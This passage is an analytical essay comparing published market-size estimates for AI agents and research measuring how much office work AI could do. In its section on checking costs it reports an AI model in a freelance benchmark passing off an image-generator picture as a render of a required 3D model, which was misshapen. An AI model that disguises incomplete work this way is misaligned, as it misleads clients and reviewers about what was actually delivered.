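People who sell or study AI agents reply that RPA failed to spread because of its fixed rules, which agents don't need. An agent is a language model that can operate other software. It can find a button that has moved or make sense of an oddly worded email, and employees can instruct it in plain language. If setting up and maintaining the automation in the example cost $5,000 a year instead of $20,000, the smaller task would be worth automating too.

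Bain (2026) has estimated the market for one kind of work that this would open up, the coordination employees do between software systems. An employee might take a budget figure from one system, check the stock in a spreadsheet, read a supplier's reply and decide whether to ask a manager. Bain argues that RPA could copy data between fields but could not make such judgements. It puts the market for software that can make them at $100 billion a year in the United States, and about $200 billion with Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand included.

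Bain builds the estimate from labour costs, using US Census data as one input. For each business function, such as sales or finance, it considers the number of employees, their pay and the share of the work that agents could do. It judges that share on six factors and puts it at 40% to 60% for customer support and for research and engineering. Operations contribute about $26 billion and sales about $20 billion, mainly because they employ so many people. Support, finance, and research and engineering contribute $6–12 billion each. Bain doesn't state in the text how much of the saved labour cost it expects sellers to collect.

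Bain's total is small compared with estimates that treat wages as the market. It is about 0.6% of the $18 trillion that Mechanize says American workers earn. It also relies on a judgement about how much of each job an agent can do, rather than on the spending of the heaviest customers. That judgement is hard to check before companies have tried using agents.

Bain says vendors are already capturing $4–6 billion of the American market, but its examples suggest that much of this may come from tools for writing software. One such tool, Cursor, has run-rate revenue of more than $2 billion. Bain's other examples are Glean, which handles employees' requests across departments, at about $200 million; Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, at $190 million; and Sierra, which resolves customers' problems, at $150 million. Programmers' willingness to pay for Cursor is weak evidence that finance departments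 will pay for agents that chase approvals.

UiPath also made a version of this argument in 2021. Its prospectus said that AI-based computer vision let its robots adapt to changing screens and varied documents. Language models are a much bigger advance, so the argument may hold this time, but UiPath's results don't yet show it. The company now sells agents as well as robots. Its growth in run-rate revenue went from 11% in October 2025 to 12% a year later, and net retention slipped from 109% to 108% between July and October 2026. These results could also mean that customers are buying their agents elsewhere, since Gartner analyst Arthur Villa has described AI as an alternative to traditional RPA.

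Ordinary customers would provide better evidence. If agents have removed the limits, the median customer should still be increasing its spending in the third year. A survey like Deloitte's, preferably run by someone who doesn't sell the product, should also find that far more than 13% of companies have over 50 automations. Companies could publish how many cases their agents finish without a person and how many hours of repair follow a software update. Revenue from finance and operations would be stronger evidence than revenue from programming, but only if customers renew, and many early buyers of AI agents have not.

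## From wage bills to market size: Foundation Capital and Bank of America

UiPath sized its market by what its heaviest customers paid for software. Many estimates for AI agents start with wages instead, and two of them show how little the wage total determines the final estimate. In April 2024 the venture firm Foundation Capital put the opportunity for AI that does office work at $4.6 trillion. In June 2025 analysts at Bank of America estimated that customers would spend $155 billion a year on AI agents by 2030. Foundation's figure is about thirty times the bank's, even though the bank started with eight times as much in wages.

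### How Foundation Capital reached $4.6 trillion

Foundation Capital added the $2.3 trillion that employers worldwide pay people in a few kinds of office job to the $2.3 trillion they spend on outsourced services, for a total of $4.6 trillion.

| Component | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Sales and marketing salaries | $1.1 trillion |
| Salaries of software engineers and data scientists | nearly $1 trillion |
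| Security and human resources salaries (the remainder) | about $0.2 trillion |
| Outsourced IT and business process services | $2.3 trillion |
| Total | about $4.6 trillion |

Foundation credits Gartner for the $2.3 trillion services half of its estimate, but the Gartner figures it quotes don't quite add up to that. Gartner put IT services at $1.5 trillion in 2024 and expected them to reach $2.3 trillion by 2028. It expected business process services to reach $303 billion by 2027. Foundation's figure matches the 2028 forecast for IT services alone, and adding business process services would bring it to $2.6 trillion. If Foundation had used the 2024 figure for IT services in place of the $2.3 trillion, its estimate of the whole market would have been $3.8 trillion. A forecast is a reasonable choice because Foundation was describing what was at stake over five years, but Foundation seems to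 have used one for only half of the total.

The two halves also overlap. Suppose an insurer pays an outsourcing firm $10 million to write software, and the firm pays its programmers $6 million of that. Gartner's figure for IT services spending includes the $10 million. Foundation counts the $6 million again in the salaries of the world's software engineers, because it includes more than 30 million engineers and data scientists wherever they work. An AI company that took over the contract at full price would collect $10 million, but Foundation's method counts $16 million.

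This double counting is a mistake, and its size is hard to estimate, but it accounts for little of the total. If a third of the engineers' pay comes from outsourcing firms, the overlap is about $330 billion, or 7% of the total. Even if every engineer in the world worked for an outsourcing firm, removing the overlap would leave $3.6 trillion.

Most of the $4.6 trillion estimate comes from leaving out two terms needed to convert wages to revenue, the share of the work that AI takes over and its price relative to wages. Foundation's essay contains good reasons to include both. Foundation notes that people still make spot checks and handle problem cases even in invoice processing. It also praises AirMDR, one of its portfolio companies, for offering security analysis "at a fraction of the cost". If customers pay a fraction of the old cost, the seller's revenue is only that fraction of what they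 used to spend. Setting each term at one half would cut the estimate to $1.15 trillion.

Foundation has backed automation companies for more than a decade, and it supports Turing, one of the two sources for its salary figures. The essay ends by inviting founders to get in touch. A large market would attract them, so Foundation had little reason to look for a smaller number.

### Bank of America's two percentages

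Estrada (2025), in *Agentic AI spending could reach $155 billion by 2030, say BofA analysts*, describes the bank's calculation. The analysts estimated that knowledge workers around the world earn $18.6 trillion a year in seven fields: sales, marketing, customer support, finance, human resources, IT and operations. They projected that agents could handle 10% of these people's workflows by 2030, and that software sellers would capture 8% of the value:

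$18.6 trillion × 0.10 × 0.08 = $149 billion

The published figure is $155 billion because the 8% is rounded. According to Benzinga's *The Agentic AI Boom Will Be Worth $155 Billion By 2030*, the percentage represents customers getting back twelve times what they spend on agents. The seller therefore receives a twelfth of the value, or about 8.33%, and a twelfth of $1.86 trillion is $155 billion. In the earlier invoice example, where a clerk's check costs $5 in pay, the seller would receive about 42 cents.

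Bank of America Institute's *On the clock* (2025) repeats the $155 billion and calls it a total addressable market (TAM). The figure is a forecast of what all sellers together will earn in one year, not a TAM in the usual sense, because the 10% is work that agents will actually be doing in 2030 and so already includes adoption. If agents could technically do half of the work, and the price stayed at a twelfth of wages, the TAM would be $775 billion. Foundation's figure would then be about six times the bank's instead of thirty.

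The wage totals are also hard to reconcile. The jobs Foundation counted fall roughly into four of the bank's seven fields. If those jobs pay $2.3 trillion, as Foundation says, the other three fields (finance, customer support and operations) would have to pay more than $16 trillion, about seven times as much, to reach the bank's total. That is possible only if "operations" covers a very large number of jobs. But doubling or halving the wage total only doubles or halves the market estimate, while plausible changes to the two percentages can change it much more.

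| Share of work that agents do | Sellers keep 3% | Sellers keep 8% | Sellers keep 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $28 billion | $74 billion | $186 billion |
| 10% | $56 billion | $149 billion | $372 billion |
| 30% | $167 billion | $446 billion | $1.1 trillion |

The largest figure in this table is forty times the smallest, and every one of them starts from the same $18.6 trillion.

### What supports the 10%

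The analysts offered the 10% as a reasonable assumption, and the surveys they presented with it showed that the market was at an early stage. In January 2025, only 6% of organisations had agents in production, while 25% were running pilots and 53% were still exploring them.

In *Machine Economy Rising*, a later research note for the investment-data company PitchBook, Yang (2026) put the world's AI-exposed work at about $20 trillion in July 2026, with agents doing roughly 1% of it, or $200 billion. To reach the bank's $1.86 trillion by the middle of 2030, the work done by agents would have to grow by about 75% a year for four years. This is possible, since AI companies have grown faster than that when they were small, but few markets this large sustain such growth.

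The best evidence for a figure near 10% comes from firms that must commit to a number in a contract. The consultancy BCG surveyed more than 115 executives at large buyers of technology services and more than 75 at the providers. The buyers expected agents to raise productivity by 30% to 40%, but most providers would commit to only 6% to 15%. A provider loses money if it promises too much, so its commitments are probably on the low side, but they are still better evidence than buyers' expectations. They cover only outsourced work, which is usually better documented than the average office job.

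Other figures are higher. In *The Digital Labor Economy*, a report by the research firm IDC, Webber, La Croce and colleagues (2025) expect AI to augment 22% of full-time employees' workload by 2030. This isn't directly comparable with the bank's 10%, because "augment" includes helping a person as well as doing the work. IDC also surveyed 823 workers, who estimated on average that AI tools saved them more than 40% of an eight-hour day. But people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI. Savings that large should also have been visible in company accounts, yet Estrada cites a McKinsey finding that more than 80% of companies saw no material effect on earnings.

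Research on which tasks AI could technically do often produces much larger shares, but it provides little evidence about when employers will hand those tasks over to AI.

### What supports the 8%

The capture rate has weaker support. A twelvefold return is a very good deal for the customer, and a seller without close competitors would try to charge more. The bank's assumption makes sense if competition is strong, or if customers heavily discount the promised savings because saving a fifth of a clerk's time doesn't let them eliminate a job.

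Older software provides a rough comparison. Foundation points out that Salesforce, the largest seller of software for sales teams, earned about $35 billion a year while companies spent $1.1 trillion on sales and marketing salaries. Salesforce's revenue was therefore about 3% of those salaries. This figure leaves out what the same teams spent on other software and includes some revenue from other departments, but it suggests that a successful tool earns little compared with the people who use it.

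Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, studied businesses that replaced freelancers with AI, using data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. Among the businesses most exposed to AI, each dollar less spent on online freelance marketplaces was accompanied by about 3 cents more spent on AI model providers. This is one of the few measured figures for what AI costs relative to the labour it replaces, but it covers only payments to model providers. A company that builds a finished service on top of a model would charge more, and employees who use a model directly spend time instructing it and checking the result.

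Google Cloud's *Shaping the future*, a report with a market estimate by BCG, assumes that software sellers will capture 10% to 30% of the pay for work that agents could do. BCG took the upper end for jobs in which agents could do more than half of the work. For other jobs, it relied on interviews and case studies of past software, which suggested 10% to 15%. On that evidence, Bank of America's 8% is slightly low.

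Prices are much higher in outsourcing contracts. In BCG's survey, about a fifth of the largest enterprises had reduced their total costs by 25% to 40% in deals that included agents, so they were still paying 60 to 75 cents for each dollar the work used to cost. That money still counts as revenue for the provider, but it is less profitable because the provider has to pay its own staff out of it.

These rates differ partly because customers are buying different things. A business that uses a model directly pays a few cents on the dollar and does the rest of the work itself, while one that buys a finished service pays someone else to check the work, fix mistakes and take the blame. A single capture rate for seven fields has to average over these different purchases, and nobody yet knows how the mix will change.

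Two of Yang's figures also suggest that the bank's estimate may be too low. Yang estimates that spending on what agents need to run, mainly models and the software around them, could reach $80–100 billion in 2026. That would be 40% to 50% of the $200 billion of work that agents supposedly do, before the agents' sellers add any profit. Either agents are far more expensive than the bank assumed, or they already do more than 1% of the exposed work. (Some of the spending may also be unrelated to agents, since Yang worked partly from the total revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI.) Either way, spending that starts at $90 billion in 2026 needs to grow by only about 15% a year to pass $155 billion in 2030.

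Bank of America's caution is a little surprising, because in 2025 its forecast was three times what most industry analysts expected. The bank's analysts were writing for clients who trade shares, and they named seven companies they covered, including Microsoft and Salesforce, as likely to benefit. A forecast well above everyone else's helps to persuade clients of that. Even so, the bank's analysts could have doubled theirs by assuming a customer return of six times instead of twelve, and few readers would have objected.

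### The argument for selling finished work

Sequoia, the venture firm whose essay on "autopilots" proposed counting all labour spending as the market, has made the best case for a high capture rate. *Generative AI's Act o1*, which it published in October 2024, argued that the move to cloud software was worth $350 billion because software companies were selling subscriptions to tools. AI companies can sell the work itself, so Sequoia measured their market by what customers spend on services, which runs to trillions of dollars.

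Its example was Sierra, which charges for each customer problem its AI resolves and passes the others to a person. A business that buys this way can compare the price of a resolved problem with what it pays now, without working out how much time the tool saves its staff. A seller that charges somewhat less than the old cost can easily make its case, and might then keep half of that cost or more.

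Sequoia also argues in its March 2026 essay that new general-purpose models threaten companies that sell tools but help those that sell finished work. The next model might do the tool's job without it, but it would also lower the cost of producing finished work, which customers would go on buying. Sequoia gives the example of Crosby, which drafts confidentiality agreements for businesses directly. Harvey, by contrast, began by selling software to law firms, though Sequoia says it is now moving quickly towards doing the work itself. Companies that make this switch risk taking work away from their existing customers, which Sequoia sees as an opening for newcomers that sold finished work from the start.

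Sequoia also addresses the difficulty of cutting salaries a piece at a time by advising founders to begin with work that companies already outsource. These companies have accepted that outsiders can do the job, have a budget for it, and are used to paying for a result. Replacing one contractor with another is also much easier than reorganising a department. Once the AI has improved on the outsourced work, the seller can move on to work that employees do. A shortage of workers may speed this up in some trades. Sequoia says the United States has lost about 340,000 accountants in five years while demand for their work has grown.

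Cheaper work could also enlarge the market. Skilled "penetration testers", who attack a company's computers to find weaknesses, are expensive, so businesses used to hire them mainly when regulations required it. XBOW sells automated tests, and Sequoia expects customers to run them continuously.

These are good reasons to count more than software budgets, but much less convincing reasons to count the entire wage bill. When a new model lowers one seller's costs, it lowers its rivals' costs too, and customers buying a standard result can easily compare offers. Sequoia described brutal competition among model makers in 2024, with the price of using GPT-4 down 98% in about a year. It thought companies selling applications would escape this because knowledge of how an industry works is harder to copy than access to a model. That may hold for claims handling in a regulated insurer, but it seems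 less likely for confidentiality agreements, which Sequoia chose as an example because they are so well defined.

Sellers have also been slow to charge in the way Sequoia recommends. More than 70% of the buyers in BCG's survey wanted to pay for outputs or outcomes in customer service and business process contracts, but about 60% of providers still charged by time or at a fixed price when they used agents. Nearly 60% of enterprises had not yet seen a measurable improvement in their total costs, which makes it hard to charge them for a share of the savings.

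The market sizes in Sequoia's essay are smaller than its conclusion suggests. The ten services it lists, from insurance brokerage to management consulting, add up to between $1.1 trillion and $1.4 trillion a year, a quarter to a third of Foundation's total. This sum assumes that prices stay at today's levels. The largest entry is consulting, which Sequoia considers mostly a matter of judgement and therefore hard to automate. But the list is only illustrative, so the full market on Sequoia's definition would be larger.

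Sequoia invests in the kind of company it describes and ends the later essay by asking founders to write in. The newsletter writer Linas notes that other big venture firms have published nearly the same thesis, and thinks the 3-cent finding should worry investors persuaded by that thesis. If the finding applied widely, a dollar of freelance spending would become a few cents of revenue for whoever sold the replacement. But the finding covers businesses that replaced freelancers themselves, and Sequoia is betting that most businesses would rather pay someone to do it for them.

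### Other published figures

Several other estimates appear to measure the same market as these two. Salesforce's chief executive, Benioff, has cited two of them. His *The Key to Tapping a $6T Digital Labor Opportunity* gives a figure of $6 trillion in its title. On an earnings call he cited a range from "a few trillion dollars" to $12 trillion, according to MarketBeat's *Salesforce Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. He credited the range to someone else's slides, apparently those of the investment firm ARK Invest, and suggested that the opportunity was larger still. Salesforce's own agents, sold as Agentforce, had run-rate revenue of about $540 million in late 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Salesforce Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). That revenue had grown by 330% in a year but was less than a hundredth of one percent of $6 trillion.

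Salesforce also sponsored the IDC report, whose headline figure of $3.34 trillion is easy to misread. It is the spending of six years added together:

$192 billion + $283 billion + $421 billion + $579 billion + $788 billion + $1,085 billion ≈ $3.35 trillion

The first amount is for 2025 and the last for 2030. A TAM is a yearly figure, so Bank of America's should be compared with $1,085 billion, which is seven times as large. IDC defines "digital labor" broadly to include agents, as well as generative AI and other automation that helps knowledge workers, and it counts both software and services.

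The report has a second headline figure, a cumulative "economic impact" of $13 trillion. This adds suppliers' revenue, gains to the companies that use AI, and what employees in these industries spend from their wages. The impact for 2030 alone is $4.64 trillion. This is close to Foundation's $4.6 trillion but doesn't confirm it, because the two calculations have almost nothing in common.

Google Cloud's figures are more carefully built. BCG took the pay of American workers in 150 job titles and judged what share of each job agents could do, from 12% for cleaners to 73% for customer service staff. It then applied the capture rate of 10% to 30% and got about $1 trillion a year for software in the United States. Extending the American ratios to the rest of the world gave about $3 trillion. Both totals assume complete adoption, with no date given.

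Google Cloud promotes a different number, about $1 trillion a year worldwide for the firms that advise on, install and maintain agents. To estimate the American part, BCG removed software for companies with fewer than 500 employees and for jobs that agents can barely help with, which left $500–550 billion. Customers typically spend 70 to 80 cents on such services for each dollar of software, which gives roughly $350–450 billion. If agents spread as cloud computing did, BCG expects $300–600 billion of the worldwide trillion by 2035–2040.

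Much of that trillion would replace existing spending. BCG later estimated the net gain for technology services at up to $200 billion over five years, after subtracting the work that agents make unnecessary. The two figures are compatible, but a consulting firm deciding how many people to hire should use the smaller one. *Shaping the future together with our partners* (Ichhpurani, 2025) acknowledges that Google Cloud commissioned the original estimate to show its partners what they could earn. BCG is one of those partners and won Google Cloud's partner award in 2025 and 2026.

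| Estimate | Amount | What it counts | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize | $60 trillion a year | Pay of all workers | Wants to automate all jobs |
| Yang, for PitchBook | $20 trillion | Work and software spending exposed to AI | Sells research to investors |
| Benioff, for Salesforce | $6 trillion | "Digital labor" | Sells agents |
| Google Cloud and BCG, software | about $3 trillion a year | Sales at full adoption | Google Cloud sells AI, often through partners |
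| Google Cloud and BCG, services | about $1 trillion a year | Advice, installation and upkeep at full adoption | BCG is also a partner |
| Webber and colleagues, for IDC | $1.09 trillion in 2030 | Spending on AI for knowledge work | Salesforce paid for the report |

Yang's $20 trillion is the exposed part of $1.4 trillion in software spending and $50 trillion in pay for knowledge workers, not a sales forecast. Yang doesn't explain how the exposed part was calculated. The $200 billion that passes through agents is likewise the value of the work, and at Bank of America's capture rate sellers would receive about $17 billion of it. The $50 trillion is also difficult to believe, because it would be five-sixths of Mechanize's total for all the pay in the world.

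Mechanize's estimate is the broadest, because it treats every wage as potential revenue. But if software could do any job for a tenth of the price, the $60 trillion would shrink as the software spread. Mechanize could reply that cheap labour would let the world produce far more than it does now, so AI sellers might eventually earn more than everyone's present wages combined. That may be true, but it depends on how much more people would want to buy, which can't be worked out from the present wage bill.

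## Studies of exposed wages: what AI could do and what is worth automating

Bank of America's analysts assumed that agents would do 10% of knowledge workers' tasks by 2030, and Foundation Capital's total holds only if AI does all of the work it covers. Researchers have tried to measure the share of work AI could take on instead of assuming it. Their results range from a few percent to most of the work, largely because some researchers estimate what AI could do, others estimate what would be worth paying to automate, and others test whether the finished work is good enough to use.

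### Rating 19,000 tasks

Most measures of exposure start from O\*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes 1,016 occupations as lists of tasks, 18,796 in all. A barber's list, for example, includes cutting hair and sterilizing instruments. Researchers rate each task for whether AI could do it or speed it up, and then combine the ratings with figures for employment and pay:

exposed wages = sum over all occupations of (number of workers × average pay × exposed share of the job)

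In the best-known ratings, by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), people and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) reports that, by this measure, 80% of American workers have some exposed tasks and 19% have at least half of their tasks exposed. Because a task can count as exposed even if a person still does half of it, an estimate that treats all the pay for exposed tasks as replaceable could be double what it should be for this reason alone.

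These ratings are a fairly good guide to where people use AI. Their correlation with use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot is above 0.7. Older measures agreed with each other much less. Schaal notes a correlation of only 0.31 between one built from patents and one built from AI test results.

The exposed share of a job depends on whether it is measured in tasks or in working time. Eloundou and colleagues counted tasks, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplementary ones, but employers mostly pay for time. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, combined O\*NET's survey data on how often workers do each task with a language model's judgements of which tasks take longer. For massage therapists, 44% of tasks were exposed but only 16% of working time, because exposed tasks such as writing treatment plans, keeping records and making referrals take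 up little of the day.

Weighting tasks by time lowers exposure for most occupations but raises it for the most exposed ones, whose exposed tasks are often long pieces of analysis or writing. It also replaces 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations, shifting the list away from clerical work. A seller who sized a market by counting tasks might therefore overestimate the market for automating clerical work and underestimate the market for automating analysts' work.

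### The Iceberg Index

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most useful study for market estimates because it gives exposure in dollars. The researchers, mostly from MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used more than 32,000 skills to describe the jobs of 151 million American workers in 923 occupations. They sorted over 13,000 AI tools by the same skills. They counted a skill as automatable if a language model could use an existing tool to do the relevant tasks. They scored each occupation by how important its automatable skills are and how common they are in the job, then weighted the scores by pay.

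The study found that AI could technically do work worth 11.7% of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year. Much of this work is administrative, financial and professional, and it is spread across the country, with South Dakota and Delaware scoring higher than California.

A much smaller figure, 2.2% of wages or $211 billion, covers computing and technology jobs, where companies have visibly adopted AI. Chopra and colleagues calculated it in the same way as the larger figure, so it measures what AI could do in those jobs, not how much work it already does. They say the $211 billion is spread over 1.9 million workers, or about $111,000 each, which looks more like their full salaries than the part that AI could replace.

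Other evidence suggests that AI is currently used for a narrow range of work. Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026), in *Where can AI be used?*, sorted AI applications and robots by the work they help with and found that 1.6% of activities accounted for more than 60% of the market value. A seller can't assume that customers will spend on the other activities just because a tool for them exists.

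Chopra and colleagues say that the index doesn't predict job losses, the speed of adoption or the net effect on employment. They compare it to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where the risk is but not when an earthquake will happen. They also call it an upper bound in one respect, because they assume that if AI has shown a skill in one occupation, it can use that skill in others. For example, a tool that summarizes legal contracts might count towards the exposure of people who summarize medical files.

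The index could also be too low, because it leaves out robots and counts only tools that companies could already use in 2025, not what the best models could do in tests. Models have improved a lot since then. The researchers checked the index by sorting states into three groups by exposure in technology jobs and comparing this with how much people there used the AI model Claude. The two agreed for 69% of states, about twice what chance would give. This supports the index's map of exposure, but it is little evidence of whether the national total should be $1.2 trillion or three times that.

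BCG's estimate for Google Cloud does imply about three times as much. To reach $1 trillion a year for American software with a capture rate of at most 30%, BCG must have counted at least $3.3 trillion of pay for work that agents could do. Part of the difference may be timing, since BCG's estimate has no date. At Bank of America's price of a twelfth of wages, the Iceberg Index would give a TAM of $100 billion a year for the United States.

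### What is worth paying for

A company that could automate a task may still find it cheaper to pay a person. In 2024 Svanberg and colleagues at MIT, in *Beyond AI Exposure*, worked out how often this was true for computer vision, software that interprets images. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a system would need to be. They then estimated the cost of building and running one, including the engineers' time, the data needed to reach that accuracy, and the computing. A company should automate the task if

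yearly cost of the system < number of workers × pay × share of time spent on the task

Their example was a small bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Bakers spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients, which a camera and a trained model could do:

5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year

A custom vision system would have cost far more than that. Across the economy, only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks went to tasks that were worth automating at the costs of the time. Svanberg and colleagues expected that even if costs fell by 20% a year, it would take decades before companies found most vision tasks worth automating.

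They also pointed out that a seller building one system for a thousand bakeries has $14.4 million of yearly savings to set against its costs. Exposed work that isn't worth automating for any single employer can still be a market for a software company, as long as the bakeries are similar enough to use the same system.

General-purpose models have since removed much of the cost that made the bakery's system uneconomic. A bakery can now send a photograph to a model that can already recognize mould, without collecting data or hiring engineers to train one. When the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it cut the price per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from $10 to $8 for input and from $50 to $40 for output, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The new model is also up to 30% faster, according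 to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Suppose the bakers take 100 photographs a day for 300 days a year, and checking each one uses 2,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens. The year's 30,000 checks would cost $600, with $480 for input and $120 for output, even with one of the most expensive models on the market. The bakery would still need a camera and a routine for using it, but the cost of computing would no longer prevent it from automating the checks.

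Harder tasks cost far more to automate. Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task in one demanding set of tests, according to O'Shei (2026), *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*. That is roughly an hour's pay for a clerk earning $50,000 a year, so the model would be much cheaper than the clerk for a task that takes a day, but more expensive for one that takes ten minutes. Companies can send easy tasks to cheaper models, but they need a way to tell in advance which tasks are easy.

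The 23% therefore can't be applied to today's language models, and the share worth automating is almost certainly higher now. The comparison behind it still matters, particularly outside rich countries, where wages are lower. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge whether it would be feasible to automate each O\*NET task, by any technology, in each of 124 countries. The exposed share ranged from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. When the model considered local conditions instead of American ones, 43.2% of the judgements for low-income countries changed from exposed to not exposed, compared with 6.7% for high-income countries.

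This is a reason to distrust global estimates that apply American ratios everywhere, such as BCG's for Google Cloud. The error in dollars is smaller than you would expect from these percentages, because rich countries pay a large part of the world's wages.

### How often the work is good enough

Exposure ratings are opinions about what AI could do. Two recent projects instead had AI do the work and asked people whether they would accept the result.

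Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, wrote more than 12,000 realistic examples of 6,648 O\*NET tasks that involve text. Five of 41 language models answered each example. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, in more than 60,000 evaluations. A rating of 7 meant that a manager would accept the work without edits, 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 that it was better.

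Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Legal work had the lowest rate of acceptable answers, at 49.8%. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models improved from roughly 60% acceptable answers in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If this pace continued, AI would do most of the tasks acceptably 88–97% of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues describe this as a fast scenario because progress might slow, but their data end before the large improvements of 2026.

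The sample favours AI because it includes only tasks that GPT-4 selected as ones where a language model could save at least 10% of the time. The 60% is therefore a share of those tasks, not of all work. The evaluators also had to imagine a manager's reaction to the work, and none of them had to send it to a customer.

Complete projects are much harder for AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the same name, developed by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It consists of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had done for pay. The AI receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the whole product, such as a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone or a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would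 accept it. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $633.

In October 2025 the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, achieved by the model Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports Anthropic's comparisons from November, in which Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 about 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. A market estimate based on what agents could do in late 2025 would now be badly out of date.

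Some of the gain by July came from giving the agents more help. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the spending limit rose from $30 a project to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Agents could also work for up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticized the work so that the first could revise it.

These limits make it possible to estimate when a buyer would save money. If a failed attempt means paying a freelancer as well, trying the AI first is worthwhile when

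cost of the attempt + cost of checking it < success rate × freelancer's price

If each AI attempt costs $150 and 15.8% succeed, trying AI first saves money only when the freelancer's price is above $949, even if checking the work is free. At a success rate of 41.3%, the threshold falls to $363. That is well below the average project price but above the median, so for most of the projects it would be cheaper to go straight to the freelancer. The calculation is unfavorable to AI in some respects. Many attempts cost less than the $150 limit, freelancers are cheap compared with American office staff, and a buyer who learned which projects suit AI would stop sending it the others.

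In the autumn of 2025, the best models produced acceptable answers to more than 70% of suitable text tasks but completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. This is partly because many of the projects need design or video software. A project also has to be complete and consistent. Scale Labs found that 35.7% of early failures involved missing or unfinished parts, such as a video that stopped too soon, and 14.8% involved inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one picture to the next.

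Even the Remote Labor Index leaves out a lot of what employees do. It excludes work that requires talking to the client, and each task comes with a written brief and all the necessary files. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that the tasks in such tests are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on 11 of its own tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two scored 65% on average against Epoch's list of requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch repeated the exercise in November with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and still no model met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2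 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. How much of a writer's pay a model's draft saves depends on how long the draft takes to correct. A draft that meets 65% of the requirements might save more than half of the writer's time if the gaps are easy to fill, or none if finding the errors takes as long as writing the article.

### Why exposed hours don't add up to saved pay

The most obvious cost that exposure figures leave out is checking the AI's work. A manager who knows that 70% of an AI's answers are acceptable doesn't know which 70%, so someone has to check them all. Checking an email takes a few seconds, but other work can take nearly as long to check as to do. In the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that was supposed to come from a 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator instead, and the 3D model was misshapen. Only someone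 who opened the 3D model in the right software would have noticed.

Using AI to check AI's work would reduce this cost, but so far it has worked poorly on projects like these. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on older models, but it passed far too many projects by newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of those by Anthropic's Opus 4.8, compared with 8.33%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it was useful for comparing them, but a client needs to know whether a particular floor plan is correct.

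Errors also matter more when tasks depend on each other. Suppose a job has five linked tasks and AI does each acceptably 70% of the time. If the failures are independent, AI does all five acceptably only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). That estimate may be too pessimistic. If errors built up this way within a task, AI should fail much more often on long tasks than on short ones, but Mertens and colleagues found that acceptance fell by only about 7 percentage points when a task took ten times as long. The Center for AI Safety found no fall. Still, an employer who can't rely on AI for one step will keep a person there before starting the next.

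A step that AI can't do may also delay the whole process. In an insurance office, for example, clerks might spend 20 minutes reading the documents for each claim before an adjuster spends 30 minutes deciding what to pay. If AI reads the documents in seconds, the office saves the clerks' time, but each adjuster can still decide only 16 claims in an eight-hour day. If claims were already queuing for the adjusters, customers get their money hardly any sooner. Once AI can do the last remaining step, the gain may be much larger than that step's share of the pay, because the whole process can run without waiting for anyone. Customer service is one of the few large office jobs in which a single request is often the whole process, so companies can count how many requests the AI resolves.

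A hypothetical accounting department shows how these effects combine. It has ten employees, each paid $60,000 for 2,000 hours a year. AI could do ten of their job's 20 tasks, so by a simple count the job is 50% exposed, which corresponds to $300,000 of the department's $600,000 annual pay.

The exposed tasks are shorter than the others and take up 40% of working time. A quarter of that time goes on small, irregular tasks that aren't worth setting up software for. The AI does 75% of the remaining work acceptably, and employees redo the rest. Checking the AI's work takes 15% as long as doing the work by hand.

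| What remains at each step | Hours a year | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|
| All working time | 20,000 | 100% |
| Time spent on the exposed tasks | 8,000 | 40% |
| Tasks worth automating | 6,000 | 30% |
| Work that needs no redoing | 4,500 | 22.5% |
| Time saved after 900 hours of checking | 3,600 | 18% |

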